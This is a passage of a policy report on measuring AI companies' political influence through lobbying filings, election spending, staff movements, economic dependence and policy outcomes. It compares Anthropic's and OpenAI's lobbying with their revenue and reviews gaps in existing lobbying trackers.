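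| Indicator | Public source and updates | A rise, if governments lose leverage | A rise, if growth brings regulation | A rise, if governments should wait | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: lobbying spending and number of lobbyists | Federal lobbying filings, quarterly | Companies are gaining influence | Companies are resisting rules they expect | Companies are preparing to write the early rules | Filings omit which side a company took |
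| Input: election spending | Federal Election Commission, monthly or quarterly, faster near elections | Legislators have more to fear | Companies expect to lose votes in Congress | Donors will shape any early law | Groups back likely winners, and some hide their donors |
| Input: staff moving between companies and government | Lobbying filings and ethics disclosures, quarterly or irregular | Officials go easy on future employers | Agencies are hiring people who can enforce rules | Officials are learning before they write rules | Filings cover lobbyists but not most advisers |
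| Dependence: AI companies' share of the stock market | Index publishers, daily | Officials fear a crash more | More people notice the industry | A bad rule would cost savers more | Analysts disagree about which companies to count |
| Dependence: AI's contribution to growth | Bureau of Economic Analysis, quarterly | Officials protect the growth figures | More people feel AI's effects | A premature rule would cost more | Imported chips inflate spending totals |
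| Dependence: government reliance on one supplier | USAspending.gov, daily, but later for defence | Threats to cancel a contract are less believable | The state has more contracts to withhold | Officials learn from use but find it harder to withdraw | Cheap or unlisted contracts hide heavy use |
| Dependence: data centres' share of local budgets | County budgets, yearly | Local officials defend the industry | Residents have more to object to | Little either way | Counties have no power over models |
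| Outcome: strength a bill loses before it becomes law | Published versions of each bill, every session | Companies are winning | Counts against this view | Legislators are removing premature clauses | Sponsors may ask for more than they expect to get |
| Outcome: time from violation to penalty | Agency and court records, case by case | Regulators are losing the ability or the will to act | Counts against this view | General law is too slow, which counts against this view | Nobody can time a violation that nobody found |
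| Outcome: concessions after market falls | Official announcements and share prices, as they happen | Investors' losses protect companies | Counts against this view | Governments may not act later, which counts against this view | Officials may have had other reasons |

### Why the inputs are hard to read

All three positions can explain a rise in lobbying. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, partly because the government was putting pressure on it. In its first-quarter filing, Anthropic (2026) listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use among its subjects, the issues in its dispute with the Defense Department. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company. Its models went offline and it rushed to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

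Companies also lobby for government support. Amba Kak, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thought they were lobbying as much for a supportive industrial policy as to deter regulation.

If election money works mainly by frightening legislators, a tracker would need to ask them what they feared as well as count the advertisements.

Anthropic's filing lists seven lobbyists. Of the three new ones, one had worked for a House committee, one for the Biden White House, and one for the Defense Department and several members of Congress. The filing lists no former posts for the other four, so anyone counting staff moves should also check the earlier filings in which they first appeared.

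Contract values can understate how much a government depends on an AI company. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). The spending data would show only $1 for an agency that moved all its document work to Claude on those terms. A better measure is how long the agency would need to replace the supplier. The Defense Department, for example, allowed 180 days to remove Claude.

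### Influence that leaves no record

Even a perfect record of lobbying would miss proposals that officials never made because they expected opposition. Bachrach and Baratz raised this problem in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), a critique of Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), which studied politics in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl judged influence largely by how often somebody got a policy adopted or blocked. He concluded that the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents, had almost no power because it neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals. But he also noted that the mayor, Richard Lee, was very good at estimating what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with".

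"Two Faces of Power" describes two kinds of power. The first is winning an open fight over a decision, and the second is keeping an issue from reaching a decision at all. When the second works best, there is no decision to study, and the people who benefit may not know they have this power because nobody has challenged them.

Low lobbying spending can mean that a company has little political power, or that it has so much that it doesn't need to spend. Suppose a senator considers a clause requiring developers to get a licence before training a very large model, but drops it because she expects it to make AI shares fall. No company has called her, so the lobbying filings show nothing, and there is no bill whose weakening could be tracked. If she had introduced the clause, developers might have spent millions fighting it, and anyone tracking their spending would have concluded that their influence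 was growing.

A year later, Bachrach and Baratz's *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) answered the objection that nobody can observe an event that didn't happen. They argued that researchers can observe a grievance and the customs and institutions that keep it off the agenda. Their example was a study of a small town where school administrators had complaints but kept quiet because they knew the town's values and its tradition of settling everything by unanimous vote.

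They also warned against the opposite mistake. A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will see them all pass, but this does not give him power over Congress. An AI company that endorses only popular bills would have an equally misleading record of success.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of nondecisions had not become a useful tool, partly because it did not separate covert control from a general bias in the system. The distinction matters for AI policy because a legislator who drops a clause after a company's warning differs from one who never thought of it.

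A tracker could partly meet this objection by starting with existing proposals, such as those in research papers, foreign laws or letters from attorneys general. Its researchers could record which ones appear in a bill in each legislature and interview the people who considered the others but dropped them. A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk would be a good first entry, because legislators in both California and New York passed one but neither state has one in force. Interviewees may misremember their reasons or give flattering ones, so the results would be rough.

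### Lobbying as a share of revenue

Lobbying spending is often compared with a company's size, which is easy to do for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and had revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its lobbying spending was therefore 0.012 per cent of its revenue, or about $1 for every $8,000.

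| Quarter | Anthropic's lobbying | Anthropic's revenue | Share | OpenAI's lobbying | OpenAI's revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.01 million | $1.38 billion | 0.073% | $0.92 million | About $3.8 billion | 0.024% |
| Second, 2026 | $1.97 million | $11.56 billion | 0.017% | $1.2 million | About $6.7 billion | 0.018% |
| Third, 2026 | $2.11 million | $16.96 billion | 0.012% | $1.53 million | About $10 billion | 0.015% |

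The figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue comes from its share prospectus, as reported in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). OpenAI does not publish accounts. The $10 billion figure for its third-quarter revenue comes from an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The 2025 figure is derived from that one, because 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) reported that revenue was about 2.6 times its level a year earlier. The same article put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion by the end of September. At that rate, its lobbying share would also be 0.012 per cent. Both companies' 2025 lobbying figures come from Legis1, a site that follows Congress.

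Anthropic's lobbying spending roughly doubled in a year while its revenue grew about twelvefold, so the ratio of lobbying to revenue fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. To keep the ratio constant, the company would have had to spend $12.4 million on lobbying in the quarter, about twice what Meta spent. It had little reason to, because a company does not need twelve times as many lobbyists to follow the same bills.

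Anthropic's influence may well have grown over that year. Its lobbying budget doubled, and many more businesses came to depend on it. Financial Express reported that the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. The company had also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. The cloud companies that hold those commitments, and their lenders, need Anthropic to be able to pay. Anthropic's lobbying total doesn't measure any of this dependence.

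The ratio can mislead in the other direction too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic was still growing fast but had returned to an operating loss. If its revenue halved in a crash and its lobbying stayed the same, the ratio would double while the company was losing customers.

Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratios of lobbying to revenue is risky, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. If OpenAI's method reduced Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, the ratios would be almost equal. It is better to publish lobbying in dollars and report economic weight separately.

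### Readings to watch until the end of 2028

The industry's political inputs, such as lobbying spending, will probably rise whether or not governments are losing the power to regulate AI companies, so policy outcomes will be more informative. Because party control also affects AI rules, researchers should compare states governed by the same party, or the same legislators' votes over time.

The FRONTIER Act would be a good test of whether governments lose the power to regulate AI companies as those companies grow. If Congress passes it with the emergency power to halt a model, while AI companies still make up as much of the stock market as they do now, that would be strong evidence that governments keep their power. If lawmakers drop that provision after developers object, or Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, that would be evidence that governments are losing it. Votes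 on chip exports while Nvidia's shares are falling would also be informative.

Researchers should define a market fall before one happens, perhaps as a 10 per cent drop in AI shares within a month. After each fall, they could list every pending federal measure on AI companies and count those that officials soften in the next 30 days, then do the same for ordinary months. If officials soften eight of ten measures after falls and three of ten in ordinary months, investors' losses are probably protecting the industry from regulation. If they soften about half in both cases, the falls make little difference.

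The view that growth brings regulation depends on the laws being enforced. A penalty or order under the Californian, New York or European rules that made a developer change its conduct within about a year of a violation would support this view. Long delays would count against it, such as the more than four and a half years Ireland took to decide the first privacy complaints against Facebook. So would a pattern in which legislatures act only in the weeks after an accident and then weaken the law.

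The case for waiting would be stronger if the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI won real changes under existing consumer law, or if more early AI statutes needed replacing, as Colorado's did. It would be weaker if a serious harm occurred that no existing law covered, and much weaker if Congress then tried to act and the industry stopped it.

Only a few such cases will occur in two years, so a single result should not change anyone's mind much. Enforcement should count for more than the number of bills introduced, because legislators can introduce a bill with almost no effort.

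### Existing trackers and their gaps

The federal lobbying database is the best starting point, and several organisations analyse it. POGO tracks lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times count of more than 500 organisations that lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier and nearly twice as many as in 2023. The Revolving Door Project (2026) publishes profiles of executives such as Sam Altman, covering their companies' lobbying and dealings with officials.

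Lobbying totals are easy to misread. The tracking site congress.wiki shows only $240,000 under "Anthropic, PBC" because the company's own much larger filings use a different client name. Under federal guidance, companies should include payments to outside firms in their totals, so adding those firms' reports can count the same money twice. Copying errors are also common. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI spent $1.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, but the quarterly figures listed by Ithildin, an unsigned online dossier, add up to $1.18 million. The original filings are the safest source.

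Federal filings don't show how much of a large technology company's lobbying spending goes to AI. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million on lobbying every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), but its filings do not divide the total by subject. Federal data also leaves out political activity in the states. In a California filing, OpenAI (2026) named a committee it sponsors, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which someone searching only federal records could miss.

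The gaps in lobbying records are much wider outside the United States. Companies on the European Union's register declare their lobbying costs only once a year, usually as a range, which is too infrequent for comparison with events such as a vote or a market fall. Britain's statutory register covers consultants who lobby ministers for clients but not companies' own staff. Canada publishes monthly reports of lobbying meetings but no spending figures. China, Japan and India have no comparable public register, although China is home to several leading open-weight developers.

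Ireland does not require spending figures either, but lobbyists there must state in their returns the result they wanted. If Congress added that requirement to the American form, trackers could see which side a company had taken on each bill.
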